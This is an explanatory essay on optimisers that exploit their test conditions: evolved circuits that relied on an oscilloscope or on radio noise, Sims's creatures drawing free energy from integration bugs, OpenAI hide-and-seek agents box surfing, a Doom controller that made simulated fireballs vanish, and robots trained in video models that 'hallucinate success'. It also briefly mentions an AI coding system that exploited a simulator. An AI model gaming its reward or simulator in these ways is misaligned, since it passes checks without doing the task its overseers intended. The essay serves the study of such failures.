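Layzell had already seen a circuit that depended on its surroundings. In 1998 he evolved a second NOT gate, this time from random starting circuits, with two transistors available. The search produced nothing useful for about 2,000 generations, then found a working gate, and its score was almost perfect within another 50. The circuit should not have worked, because it had no connection to the 0-volt line.

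The missing connection ran through the oscilloscope Layzell was using to observe the output. An oscilloscope draws a very small current from whatever it measures, as if it were a resistor of 10 million ohms leading to 0 volts. The gate used this path and stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope. Boards with other transistors gave almost the same score, so the gate did not depend on particular transistors. Layzell later simulated the gate in SPICE with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, and it worked.

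Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. The circuits were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances in their supply voltage, even though the laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering. Reloading a circuit restored it whether the iron was on or off, but only if the computer set the switches in their original order. Bird and Layzell suggest that the circuit needed some starting condition, such as a charge left in a particular place, that only the original order produced.

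Jason Lohn, who led an evolved hardware group at NASA's Ames Research Center, described similar experiences in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004). Researchers sometimes powered a circuit through a faulty wire by mistake. When they repaired the wire, the most promising circuits often stopped working.

### Physics outside the device

Even a perfect simulation of the radio's transistors, switches and copper tracks would not have reproduced its output, because the oscillation originated in other machines. The simulated circuit would have been a sensitive amplifier with almost nothing to amplify. To reproduce the output, the simulation would also have to include the room and the signals in it.

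Unlike the simulations of Thompson's circuit, a simulation of this circuit alone would have correctly shown that it was not an oscillator. The physical test suggested that it was, because the laboratory contained a source of oscillations that other places may lack. Testing on real hardware therefore does not eliminate the reality gap, since the laboratory may differ from the places where people use the device.

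Bird and Layzell were less interested in the failure than in how the circuits had acquired a sensor that nobody designed. They knew of only one earlier device that had done this, made by the British cybernetician Gordon Pask in 1958. Pask placed electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, where iron threads grew along the paths of strongest current and dissolved where no current flowed. He supplied more current whenever the system behaved as he wanted. In about half a day, he had a network of threads that responded differently to tones of 50 and 100 Hz.

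They argue that simulating the evolution of such a sensor is practically impossible. A programmer has to specify in advance how the surroundings can affect each part of the simulated device, and can include only the influences that seem relevant, since otherwise the computation becomes unmanageable. Results like these led Harding and colleagues to look for materials with more physical effects to exploit. They used a version of the evolvable motherboard to apply voltages to a liquid crystal display, and evolved settings that made the display distinguish between tones.

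The argument about simulation is convincing for a simulator written before anyone knows what the search will find, but it does not show that the physics cannot be simulated. Once Layzell knew about the oscilloscope, a single resistor was enough to represent it. Engineers could presumably add a radio source and an antenna to a circuit simulation in the same way, but they would first have to suspect that these mattered.

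### What was due to the score and what to the room

The radio evolved partly because the fitness function rewarded noise, sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, and set no minimum amplitude. It also depended on radio waves in the room and on the motherboard, which had a long track and a switch with very high resistance.

If Layzell had used the same function in a room shielded from radio waves, amplifiers would still have earned points for noise. They would probably have earned few of the other points, because noise rarely has a steady frequency near 25 kHz. Sampling for longer in the original room would have lowered the receivers' scores, because their frequencies fluctuated. Requiring at least 100 millivolts would have excluded the signals he measured. Neither longer sampling nor a minimum voltage would exclude a receiver that picked up a strong, steady signal, because the origin of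 a signal cannot be determined from a circuit's output. Removing the points for noise would also have caused a problem, since Layzell had found that the search needed them to get started.

Dharna and colleagues classify the radio as a case of exploiting the environment rather than the reward. The way the device would behave in use supports this only in part. It would presumably lose its signal away from the computers, which is a fault in the test conditions. But its frequency would fluctuate even beside them, so it would not be the steady oscillator Layzell wanted, which is a fault in how he measured success.

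The NOT gate and the soldering-iron oscillators are clearer examples of dependence on surroundings. Their scores were accurate, because the gate did invert its input and the oscillators did oscillate. A better scoring formula applied to the same measurements would not have exposed this dependence.

Testing on more hardware might not have exposed it either. Thompson's plan to use several chips at once addresses variation between chips, but all the chips in one laboratory can receive the same radio waves. To detect this dependence, the experimenters would also have to vary the surroundings, for instance by unplugging the oscilloscope, switching off nearby equipment or moving the board to another building. They could not remove every possible source of the radio waves, because the motherboard needs a computer to set its switches.

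## Evolved creatures that exploited errors in simulated physics

The circuits of Thompson and Layzell ran on real hardware, so whatever they exploited was physically possible. A search that runs entirely in software has no such limit. In the early 1990s Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher at the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, used an evolutionary algorithm to design animated creatures, and some of them moved in ways that violate the laws of mechanics. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a four-minute video, shows successful creatures swimming, walking, jumping and competing for a green cube. His project web page also links to bloopers, in which creatures scored well by methods he had not expected.

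### How Sims evolved bodies and controllers

Sims's creatures were made of rigid rectangular blocks connected by movable joints. Other researchers had already used search to find ways of moving a figure that a person had drawn, but Sims let the algorithm design the figure as well.

Each creature was built from a set of inherited instructions. Each instruction gave the size of a block, the type of joint that attached it to the previous block, and any further blocks to add. An instruction could refer back to itself, so a single one could produce a chain of similar segments, and one mutation could change them all. Each instruction also contained a small control network that combined readings from sensors for joint angle, contact and light, using simple operations such as sums, comparisons and oscillating waves, to set the forces at the joints.

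To test swimmers, the simulator turned off gravity and applied drag to every moving surface. Sims scored each creature on its speed over about ten simulated seconds, giving extra weight to the final part of the trial so that a creature could not win with one push at the start.

A population usually had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived each generation, and those with the highest scores had the most offspring. A run of 100 generations took about three hours on 32 processors and could test up to 30,000 creatures. Many of the resulting swimmers wagged a tail or paddled, and some wound through the water like snakes.

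### Moving by hitting themselves

In *The Power of Simulation*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles describes creatures that grew paddle-like limbs and moved by hitting themselves with them. The creatures exploited an error in how the simulator handled conservation of momentum.

In reality, a creature cannot propel itself by hitting its own body with a paddle. The body pushes back on the paddle equally hard, so the two pushes cancel and the creature's overall motion does not change. For the same reason, an astronaut drifting in empty space cannot change course by slapping her own leg. But a simulator has to calculate both pushes, and if the results are unequal, the difference sets the whole creature moving. Suppose each stroke gives the body 1 unit of momentum forwards and the paddle only 0.9 units backwards. The creature then gains 0.1 units per stroke with nothing outside pushing it,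 and it can repeat the stroke indefinitely.

Hayles gives no source for this detail, although she had seen Sims's videotape and discussed it at length with a colleague, Nicholas Gessler. Lehman and colleagues tell a similar story about creatures that Sims evolved to jump. If the corners of two body parts touched in a certain way, an error in the collision code threw the creature into the air. The two accounts may describe the same bug.

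Such cases led Sims to warn, in a passage Hayles quotes, that any bug that lets energy leak into the simulation, and even round-off errors, "will inevitably be discovered and exploited by the evolving creatures". Round-off errors arise because a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. "Inevitably" is too strong if taken literally, because the algorithm can exploit an error only if some mutation triggers it and raises the creature's score. But a run includes tens of thousands of trials, so even a bug that is hard to trigger can be found.

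### Why fast twitching paid

Sims's first simulator used the Euler method, the simple time-stepping rule that adds energy to a weight on a frictionless spring. According to Lehman and colleagues, the method worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate when the motion was fast. Some swimmers exploited this by rapidly twitching small body parts. The accumulated errors gave them free energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

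For such a weight, the gain at each step depends on how fast it swings. Let x be the weight's distance from its resting point, v its velocity and w its frequency in radians per second, so that one full swing takes 2π/w seconds. The spring accelerates the weight by −w²x. With a time step of h seconds, the Euler method calculates the next position and velocity as

x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hw²x.

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + w²x²). When the new values go into this formula, the terms containing the product xv cancel, and the result is

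E′ = (1 + w²h²) E.

The factor in brackets is greater than 1 wherever the weight is in its swing, so the errors never average out. With a step of 0.01 seconds, 100 steps make up one simulated second. A weight that starts with 1 unit of energy then ends the second with the following amounts:

| Frequency w | Time for one swing | Energy after one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3 s | 1.01 |
| 5 | 1.3 s | 1.28 |
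| 10 | 0.63 s | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.31 s | 50 |
| 30 | 0.21 s | 5,500 |

The fast weight gains more energy partly because it completes more swings, but it also gains more per swing. A single swing increases the energy by about 6.5 percent at w = 1 and about 87 percent at w = 10.

Drag can hide such an error in ordinary motion. If drag removes energy at a rate of c per second, the factor for each step becomes 1 − hc + w²h². If c = 0.5, drag would in reality drain about 40 percent of the energy in a second. At w = 5, the simulated weight still slows down and ends the second with about 78 percent of its energy, so anyone who watched only the slower movements would conclude that the simulator worked. At w = 10, the weight ends the second with about 165 percent of the energy it started with.

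The formula may also explain why the twitching parts were small. A block with a hundredth of the mass on an equally stiff spring swings ten times as fast. Sims's joints behaved somewhat like springs when they bent beyond their limits, because a restoring force then acted on them. But a swimmer whose controller drives several joints is much more complicated than a weight on a spring, so the table doesn't show how much energy any particular creature gained.

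By the time he published, Sims had replaced the Euler method with a Runge-Kutta method, which calculates the forces at several points within each step. His version also estimated the error and adjusted the step size accordingly. For the spring with w = 10 and steps of 0.01 seconds, a standard fourth-order Runge-Kutta method loses about a millionth of the energy in a second, while the Euler method multiplies it by 2.7. Runge-Kutta needs four force calculations per step instead of one, but its greater accuracy permits longer steps. *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, about a later project of the same kind, reports Sims's comment that the physics was the hardest part of the code to write and took more than 95 percent of the processor time.

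Another early problem came from a badly worded goal, so better integration did not help. When Sims rewarded land creatures for their average speed over the ground, the search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some with a somersault. The physics was right, since a real tower of the same shape would fall just as fast. Sims kept the physics and let each creature settle on the ground before scoring began.

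### Errors in contact and collision

Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of elastic cells in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues report that the search reduced the robots to a few cells. During the long steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision and applied a force to push them out. The ground did not resist the cells for part of the way in, but the force pushed them all the way out, so the correction could add energy. The robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground.

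Sims's swimmers had to move fast to cause large errors. In Cheney's system, the simulator's accuracy depended on the design of the robot's body, so testing it with large robots would have revealed little. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the robots' minimum size and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

In NERO, a video game released in 2005, robots evolve while people play. Players put walls around the robots to teach them to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved an unexpected wiggle that carried them straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in the commercial game engine that calculated their movements.

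In 1996, David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point in the air. When they modified the simulator, they accidentally disabled the arm's main motor, which turned it towards distant targets, so the simulated arm could do less than the real one. Evolution then took five times as long, but it found another way to turn the arm. The arm slowly moved its elbow away from the target and whipped it back, and inertia, a legitimate physical effect, swung the whole robot round.

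Two other stories from the collection, the numerical overflow in Feldt's brakes and the overlapping atoms in Punch's carbon model, involve similar exploits without moving creatures. Agents trained to play hide-and-seek also exploited collision errors, and in 2026 an AI coding system exploited errors in how a solar-panel simulator traced rays of light.

### Catching the exploits

In *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, Taylor and Massey describe rebuilding Sims's system in 1999 and 2000 with a commercial physics engine from MathEngine, their employer. Some creatures evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at its time step of 0.05 seconds. Errors built up until the creature "exploded", with its parts flying off in random directions.

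Because the fitness functions rewarded movement, an explosion could presumably have earned a high score. Taylor and Massey therefore made the program stop any trial in which it detected impossibly high velocities. The engine also issued warnings when a calculation was about to fail, and the program abandoned any creature that caused too many. After more experience with this and other engines, Taylor and Massey concluded that all had weaknesses that an evolutionary algorithm would almost inevitably encounter. They worked for a manufacturer of such engines, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

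These checks catch dramatic failures, but they could miss a swimmer that gains a little energy with each twitch, since it might never reach an impossible velocity or cause a warning. Checking the creature's energy would be more sensitive, because its kinetic energy cannot grow by more than the work done by its joints and gravity. However, the program would have to calculate that work separately from the faulty motion and allow for ordinary numerical error.

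Watching the winner takes less work. In *EC surprising us again*, a March 2026 blog post from the University of Tsukuba, a teacher describes how a student evolved soft robots with a standard genetic algorithm as a warm-up for a larger project. The student sent a graph of the best score in each generation, which started low, rose and levelled off, as the teacher would expect from a successful run. But the teacher knew that the task was tricky and asked for a video, which showed that the best robot had exploited a bug in the physics and was flying away.

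The graph could not have revealed the exploit, because a search can improve in the same way whether it exploits a bug or solves the task. The video revealed it because viewers know such a robot should not fly. The post points out that a similar failure could occur in problems that are harder to visualise. Even a walking robot that is 20 percent too fast might look normal on video.

### How much a collection of anecdotes can prove

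Lehman and colleagues gathered their stories by writing to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. Everyone behind a selected story became a co-author, including Sims, so most of the accounts are firsthand, which makes them better evidence than laboratory folklore. Still, many contributors described events from long before, and the twitching swimmers appeared in the collection 24 years after Sims presented his creatures.

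Stories in the collection that did not come from its co-authors need more caution. For example, the collection says that Thompson's tone detector worked only at laboratory temperatures, but Thompson, who is not a co-author, found only occasional errors outside that range.

The larger difficulty is that the collection does not show how many projects the submissions were drawn from. Suppose, for simplicity, that all 90 submissions had described exploits. They could have come from 180 projects, half of which ran into one, or from 9,000 projects with a rate of 1 percent. Lehman and colleagues write that the diversity of the stories shows how common and widespread such surprises are. The stories involve many simulators and tasks, which is good evidence that the surprises are widespread but little evidence that they are common. Layzell's oscillator experiment is more informative about frequency,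 because he and Bird reported how many of the runs had succeeded.

Selecting for surprising stories can also leave exploits out. A researcher who expected a bug and quickly fixed it had no surprise to report, and nobody could submit an exploit they hadn't noticed. Without the video, the Tsukuba robot might have passed as a success. Exploits could therefore be more or less common than the stories suggest.

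One well-documented case is enough to establish that a failure can happen, and how, especially if someone can check the mechanism independently. For instance, a reader can derive the Euler method's energy gain in a few lines of algebra, without relying on Sims's memory.

The sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, came out in August 2026 and is more explicit about its sources. Of its 26 accounts, 16 are new and come directly from the scientists involved. Dharna and colleagues took the other ten from public material such as interviews and scientific papers, sometimes asking the researchers for clarification or details. They set the researchers' own words apart as quotations and list the source of each anecdote. They also opened a public repository for new cases. The two collections are not fully independent, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote both.

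Dharna and colleagues mostly left out staged tests, in which researchers construct a situation to see whether an AI system will deceive or threaten someone. They wanted behaviour that had surprised people working on something else, which avoids the objection that the experimenters provoked it. But this choice also excludes experiments in which researchers can set the number of trials in advance and report how many produced the behaviour.

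## Hide-and-seek agents that exploited a physics engine

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against each other. Each team's task became harder as its opponents improved, whereas most of Karl Sims's creatures had a fixed task, such as swimming fast. The researchers wanted to know whether an autocurriculum, the series of new problems that competing agents create for each other, could produce complex skills that nobody had rewarded directly. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) reports that the agents learned to build shelters and climb ramps, and that they also exploited faults in the simulated world.

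### The game and the training

The agents played in MuJoCo, a physics engine that lets bodies sink slightly into each other. Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. It lasted 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

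Each agent was a sphere that could push itself across the floor and turn, grab the nearest object so that the two moved together, or lock an object in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

After the preparation phase, the hiders received +1 at each step if they were all hidden from the seekers and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp. Agents that went too far outside a square 18 metres wide received −10.

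The researchers used a standard form of reinforcement learning. A neural network chose the agents' actions, and after each batch of games the algorithm slightly raised the probability of actions that had earned more reward than expected. Both teams used the same network, so they always faced opponents of about their own skill. The training was very large for its time. The standard model needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach the fourth of its six strategies. This took only 34 hours because many computers ran games in parallel.

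### Six strategies

The strategies appeared in this order. The numbers of games are approximate, and the last number comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*.

| Strategy | Team | Games played by then | Possible with real objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing and running away | Both | Early in training | Yes |
| Building a shelter from boxes and walls | Hiders | 25 million | Yes |
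| Climbing into the shelter with a ramp | Seekers | 100 million | Yes |
| Moving the ramps to the edge and locking them | Hiders | 110 million | Yes |
| Riding a box to the shelter ("box surfing") | Seekers | 380 million | No |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | 458 million | Yes |

Nobody built robots to try these strategies, so the last column is inferred from ordinary mechanics, assuming that real boxes and ramps would have brakes in place of the lock.

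The researchers had expected the ramp defence to be the final stage. About 270 million games later, the seekers began to drag a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, according to Quanta Magazine.

Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three other behaviours that surprised the researchers. In rare cases, hiders took a box and ran away with it endlessly. Hiders also removed ramps from the play area by exploiting the contact physics, and seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

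Agents could run away because the rules at first set no boundary, not because of an error in the physics. A real robot in a large enough field could do the same. The launches are harder to classify, because a real vehicle can also leave a ramp with upward speed and the researchers do not report whether the simulated jumps were higher than they should have been. Box surfing and the removal of ramps were exploits of the simulator.

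### How a seeker could ride a box

A real robot on wheels or legs moves forward by pushing backwards on the ground. In Baker and colleagues' simulation, an agent's movement action instead applied a force directly to its own body, and nothing received the opposite push. This simplification did little harm while the agent stood on the floor, because friction could have supplied a similar force. But the agent could apply the same force while standing on something else or in the air.

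A seeker on top of a box could grab the box, which tied the two together, and then push itself towards the hiders. If the seeker has mass m, the box has mass M and the push is F, the two accelerate together at

(F − friction) / (m + M),

where friction is the resistance of the floor to the sliding box. A wheeled robot holding on to the box could not drive the pair along the floor, because the pushes between robot and box would cancel, as they should have done when Sims's creatures hit themselves. The robot could at best shuffle the box forwards by jerking its weight about, as a person can do on a chair without touching the floor.

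A robot with a fan could ride a box by pushing against the air. The *Computation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation suggests modeling jets and propellers with a force fixed to a body. The hide-and-seek agents moved as if each carried a small jet engine, although the researchers had only wanted a simple substitute for walking.

Sims's creatures gained extra momentum from a bug, whereas MuJoCo correctly calculated the motion from the forces it was given. Smaller time steps or a more accurate contact model would therefore not have prevented box surfing.

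### How a ramp could leave the play area

Removing a ramp depended on how the engine handles contact. Many engines treat solid bodies as perfectly hard, so they can touch but not overlap. When bodies come into contact, MuJoCo computes a compromise between the motion a body would have if nothing were in its way and the motion that would push it back out of the other body.

Suppose an agent presses a ramp of mass m straight against a wall with force F. Without the wall, the ramp would accelerate towards it at a = F/m. If friction is ignored, MuJoCo chooses the acceleration x that minimises

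m(x − a)² + (x − a_ref)² / R,

where a_ref is the acceleration that would return the ramp to the surface of the wall, and R is a positive number that determines how soft the contact is. The solution is a weighted average of the two accelerations:

x = (mRa + a_ref) / (mR + 1).

The outward acceleration works like a spring and grows with the depth of the overlap, so a_ref = −k × depth when the ramp is at rest. The ramp stops sinking when x is zero, which gives

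depth = RF / k.

With R and k fixed, pushing twice as hard makes the ramp sink twice as deep. The depth would be zero only if R were zero, which MuJoCo does not allow. With sensible settings and moderate forces, the depth is tiny.

Baker and colleagues do not explain how a ramp got from slight overlap to outside the play area. If there was an outer wall, the ramp must have gone through it or over it. The hiders may have pushed the ramp past the middle of a thin wall. The shortest way out would then be on the far side, and the force separating the ramp from the wall would push it out there. Grabbing may have helped, because the engine also treats the tie between agent and ramp as a soft constraint. When the tie conflicts with the wall, the engine can partly satisfy both constraints and let the ramp sink further.

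All real materials deform a little, as MuJoCo's developers point out in defense of soft contact, but a real ramp forced into a wall will stop, dent or break, or damage the wall. It cannot pass through the wall intact. The missing ramps suggest that the simulator did not always prevent physical impossibilities, although Quanta Magazine wrote that it prevented ones such as agents walking through walls.

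### Repairs and what followed

To deal with endless running, the researchers penalised agents 10 points for leaving the play area, ten times what they earned for a step of successful hiding. All six strategies in the table emerged with this rule in place, and the hiders built shelters inside the square. By the test that Dharna and colleagues apply to the StarCraft agents, endless running counts as a flaw in the reward, because the researchers fixed it by subtracting points.

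In a simpler version of the game, with a single fixed room, both teams also lost points if they took an object outside. Baker and colleagues do not say that the missing ramps prompted this rule, but it would discourage removing a ramp. Hiders in this version could not lock ramps. They learned to pull the ramp into the room with them and then block the doors with boxes, which kept the ramp from the seekers without breaking any law of physics.

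The researchers do not report changing the simulator to stop box surfing. The hiders learned to counter it by locking the boxes during the preparation phase, but their average reward kept falling afterwards, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time before locking every box. Teams of three locked 36 percent more boxes than a single hider. An obvious repair, letting agents push themselves only while they touched the floor, should have stopped the surfing, although it might have created new faults, for example at the edge of a ramp.

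Another variant of the game shows that a penalty can change how agents carry out a strategy without eliminating it. The seekers scored by collecting 50 pieces of food, and the hiders lost whatever the seekers gained. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the still-immobile seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. This was legitimate physics, since a person can also push a switched-off robot.

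To keep the hiders near the food, the researchers penalised them one point for going too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase. When the researchers removed the penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers with half as much training, and one hider stayed inside the trap with them. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning to trap the seekers took twice as long. The hiders then stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. The experiment shows how agents can keep a successful strategy and adapt it to a new rule.

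OpenAI's announcement of the study said that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine. Baker and colleagues suggested future research on preventing such behaviour. They had no general method for preventing it, and each rule they added dealt with behaviour that someone had already noticed or foreseen.

### What competition added

An agent with a fixed task has little left to learn once it has solved it. In hide-and-seek, each team's solution gave the other team a new problem, which affected which faults were worth exploiting. The simulator allowed seekers to ride on boxes, or "box surf", from the first game, but this offered little extra reward while they could still drag a ramp to the shelter. Box surfing became valuable when the hiders adopted the legitimate defence of locking the ramps at the edge.

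This explanation fits the order of events, but the researchers did not test it by training seekers against hiders that never improved. They compared the hide-and-seek agents with agents rewarded for reaching situations they had rarely visited. A single such agent moved the boxes a great deal when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, but much less when it also depended on their rotation and velocity. The researchers measured movement and did not look for exploits, so the comparison doesn't show whether an agent without opponents would have discovered surfing.

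Competition alone was not enough. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls but left everything else random, only four strategies emerged. With one agent on each side, no walls, and the same boxes and starting positions in every game, only two emerged. Competition is also not necessary for finding simulator errors in general, since Sims's twitching swimmers had no opponents.

An opponent can also limit the damage from an exploit, as the hiders did when they locked the boxes. But the algorithm trains a team only against behaviour that lowers its reward. An exploit that did not affect the score, or that the other team could not counter, would remain until a person noticed it.

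### What the agents did not have

The agents received only numbers as input: the position, velocity and size of whatever was visible within a 135-degree cone, the distances measured by 30 range sensors, each agent's team, and the time left to prepare. A second network, which estimated future reward during training, also received information about hidden objects. Neither network had access to the engine's code or a description of its equations.

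The agents received no information about the researchers or the behaviour they intended. A seeker that saw a hider earned the same +1 whether it had walked there or surfed there on a box. The agents found the faults through reward alone, so this is a case of blind search even though the behaviour looks planned.

Baker and colleagues do not trace how the first seekers learned to surf, but they could have learned it gradually. Agents in training choose their actions partly at random, so some seekers would occasionally have moved from a ramp onto a nearby box and pushed themselves while holding it. If this brought a hider into view more often than expected, the algorithm made the same actions more likely in later games. By the time surfing appeared, the agents had played about 91 billion time steps, so even a rare accident could have happened many times.

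The network learned something about how the engine behaves, since surfing takes several actions in the right order. But the agents had never acted in any other world, so their training gave them no way to distinguish a fault in the simulator from ordinary physics.

The agents' skills were also narrow. The researchers gave the trained agents five new tasks, including building a shelter around a cylinder. Although hiders had built shelters in hundreds of millions of earlier games, the trained agents learned this task slightly more slowly than agents with no previous training and reached the same final score.

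## An agent that exploited a learned simulator of Doom

Programmers wrote MuJoCo's equations by hand, so OpenAI's researchers could work out why a seeker was able to ride a box. A learned simulator, also called a world model, replaces such equations with a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what happens after each action. A program feeds the network's predictions back into it to imitate the original environment, and a search can test designs in that imitation.

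In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom by letting it practise only in a learned simulator of the game. In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting.

### The three parts of the system

In the level, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). A player solves the task by averaging more than 750 steps over 100 games.

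Ha and Schmidhuber first recorded 10,000 games in which a program chose its moves at random. They used these recordings to train an image compressor to reduce each 64 × 64-pixel frame to 64 numbers, then reconstruct the frame from them as closely as possible.

The second part, the predictor, is a network with a memory (its "hidden state") that it updates at every step. From the current 64 numbers, the player's move and this memory, it calculates a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers. To advance the game, the program draws one set of numbers from this distribution and feeds it back into the predictor, without needing to produce an image. The predictor also estimates the probability that the player has just died, and the game ends if this probability exceeds 50 percent. Ha and Schmidhuber explain in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version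 of the paper, that a fixed cutoff was more stable than deciding each death at random.

The third part, the controller, chooses each move from a weighted sum of its inputs. These are the 64 numbers for the current frame and 1,024 numbers from the predictor's memory, so the controller has only 1,088 weights, compared with about 1.7 million in the predictor and 4.4 million in the compressor. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the controller's weights, testing 64 candidates per generation and scoring each by its average survival time over 16 simulated games.

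### How the fireballs disappeared

The controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing a single shot in some simulated games. When a fireball began to form, the controller could sometimes make it vanish by moving, which is impossible in the real game.

Unlike Doom's own program, the learned simulator kept no list of monsters and fireballs, and it did not even reproduce the number of monsters correctly. A fireball was only a pattern in the memory and in the numbers representing the frame, and it lasted only if the predictor calculated from that pattern that the next frame would contain one. Because the player's moves also entered this calculation, a suitable series of them could lead the predictor to a state from which it calculated a room without fireballs.

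The controller's access to the memory made such a series of moves easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this access to letting a player see all the internal states of a game engine instead of only the screen. At every step, the controller could read the memory and choose a move that changed it, though it could not overwrite the memory directly.

The predictor also runs during the real game, and the controller reads the same 1,024 numbers. These numbers help determine what happens in the simulated game, but in the real game they only follow events. A controller that has learned to steer the predictor's memory can still do so in the real game, but this doesn't affect the monsters.

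This explanation follows from how the system works, but Ha and Schmidhuber do not report training a Doom controller without access to the memory. Without that access, the controller might also have played worse. In a car-racing task, a controller trained in the actual racing program averaged 632 points when given only the current frame and 906 when also given the memory.

The evolutionary algorithm itself used only survival times, so this was still blind search.

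### Making the predictions more random

Ha and Schmidhuber defended against this exploit by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the predictor's draws are. At a temperature of 1, the program draws from the predictor's distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely outcomes, and higher ones make unlikely outcomes more common.

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, and the predictor gives a monster a probability p of firing. The usual way of applying a temperature τ changes this probability to

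p^(1/τ) / (p^(1/τ) + (1 − p)^(1/τ)).

If p is 10 percent, the monster fires 1.2 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 13 percent of the time at 1.15. At 0.1, the probability falls to about 3 in 10 billion. The real predictor's distribution is more complicated, but at 0.1 its monsters likewise did not fire, whatever the agent did.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied.

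| Temperature | Average score in the learned simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | – | 210 ± 108 |

At a temperature of 0.1, the controller had a nearly perfect score in the simulator but did no better than random moves in the real game. No simulated monster fired, so the controller could survive without manipulating the predictor. Good and bad controllers survived equally long, so the search had no difference in score by which to select the better ones.

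Even at a temperature of 1.0, the controller scored about a quarter lower in the real game than in the simulator. At 1.15, it scored higher in the real game. The simulated game was now harder than the real one because its fireballs moved less predictably and the player sometimes died for no visible reason.

Randomness presumably helps because a trick that requires an exact sequence of predicted states fails when a random draw changes the sequence. Dodging a fireball depends less on an exact sequence, and a controller that can do it despite random variation can also do it in the real game. Engineers vary friction and mass in hand-written simulators for much the same reason. With too much randomness, however, survival depends more on luck, so each score is less useful for finding a better controller. The controller trained at 1.30 barely solved the task, but its scores in the real game varied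 much less. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute the smaller variation to a less risky strategy.

No one could have identified 1.15 as the best setting from the simulated scores alone, because they fall steadily as the temperature rises. Finding it required comparing results in the real game. That is easy with Doom, but with a robot it requires the physical trials that the simulator was meant to replace.

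### Errors that nobody wrote

Sims's swimmers gained energy by twitching because of a time-stepping rule that a programmer had chosen and whose effect anyone could calculate. The vanishing fireballs came instead from the predictor's 1.7 million weights acting together, so there was no faulty line of code to correct. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in a learned simulator as optimising against the quirks of a neural network.

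Unlike hand-written physics, which goes wrong where one of its assumptions fails, a learned simulator tends to go wrong where it had little training data. Ha and Schmidhuber write that a controller that exploits the predictor's errors usually does so by reaching states unlike those in the recordings.

The simulator was trained on recordings of a player that moved at random and survived for about 210 steps on average. Few of these recordings probably showed long games or deliberate dodging, yet the search selected controllers that survived for a long time. The simulator could therefore be accurate on typical recordings but unreliable in the situations that those controllers reached.

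Realistic images also give little assurance that a learned simulator captures what matters for a task. The compressor reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's walls in detail, but in the racing task it failed to reproduce the road tiles that earned points.

For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed running the trained controller in the real environment, adding the new recordings to the data, and retraining both the predictor and the controller. Robotics researchers have since tried versions of this.

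### Robots trained in generated video

Newer learned simulators generate video of what a robot's cameras would see after each movement. They can show towels folding and liquids spilling, which are difficult to describe with equations. But they make mistakes when the robot touches things. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) found in *PlayWorld* that the most common mistake was "hallucinated success", in which the video shows the robot completing a task it would fail in reality.

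They blamed the training data, which usually come from people demonstrating a task by remote control and mostly show successes. To test this, they trained one video model on six hours of demonstrations and another of the same kind on six hours of robot play. During play, one AI model proposed tasks and another tried to carry them out, often clumsily, for up to eight hours without supervision. The two video models predicted successful actions about equally well, but for missed grasps, the one trained on play had a 17 percent lower error on a standard measure of how different two images look.

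This mattered when the researchers used reinforcement learning to improve the robot's control program inside the video models. They report that training in the model built from the full 30 hours of play data improved success on the real robot by up to 65 percent. Gains were smaller with the model trained on demonstrations, and training became unstable. The control program exploited failures that the model wrongly counted as successes, and performance on the real robot fell.

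A model trained on varied recordings of people playing freely with the objects still often produced blurry video and was the worst at predicting how well control programs would do. Yin and colleagues suggest that the people's movements were too unlike the robot's.

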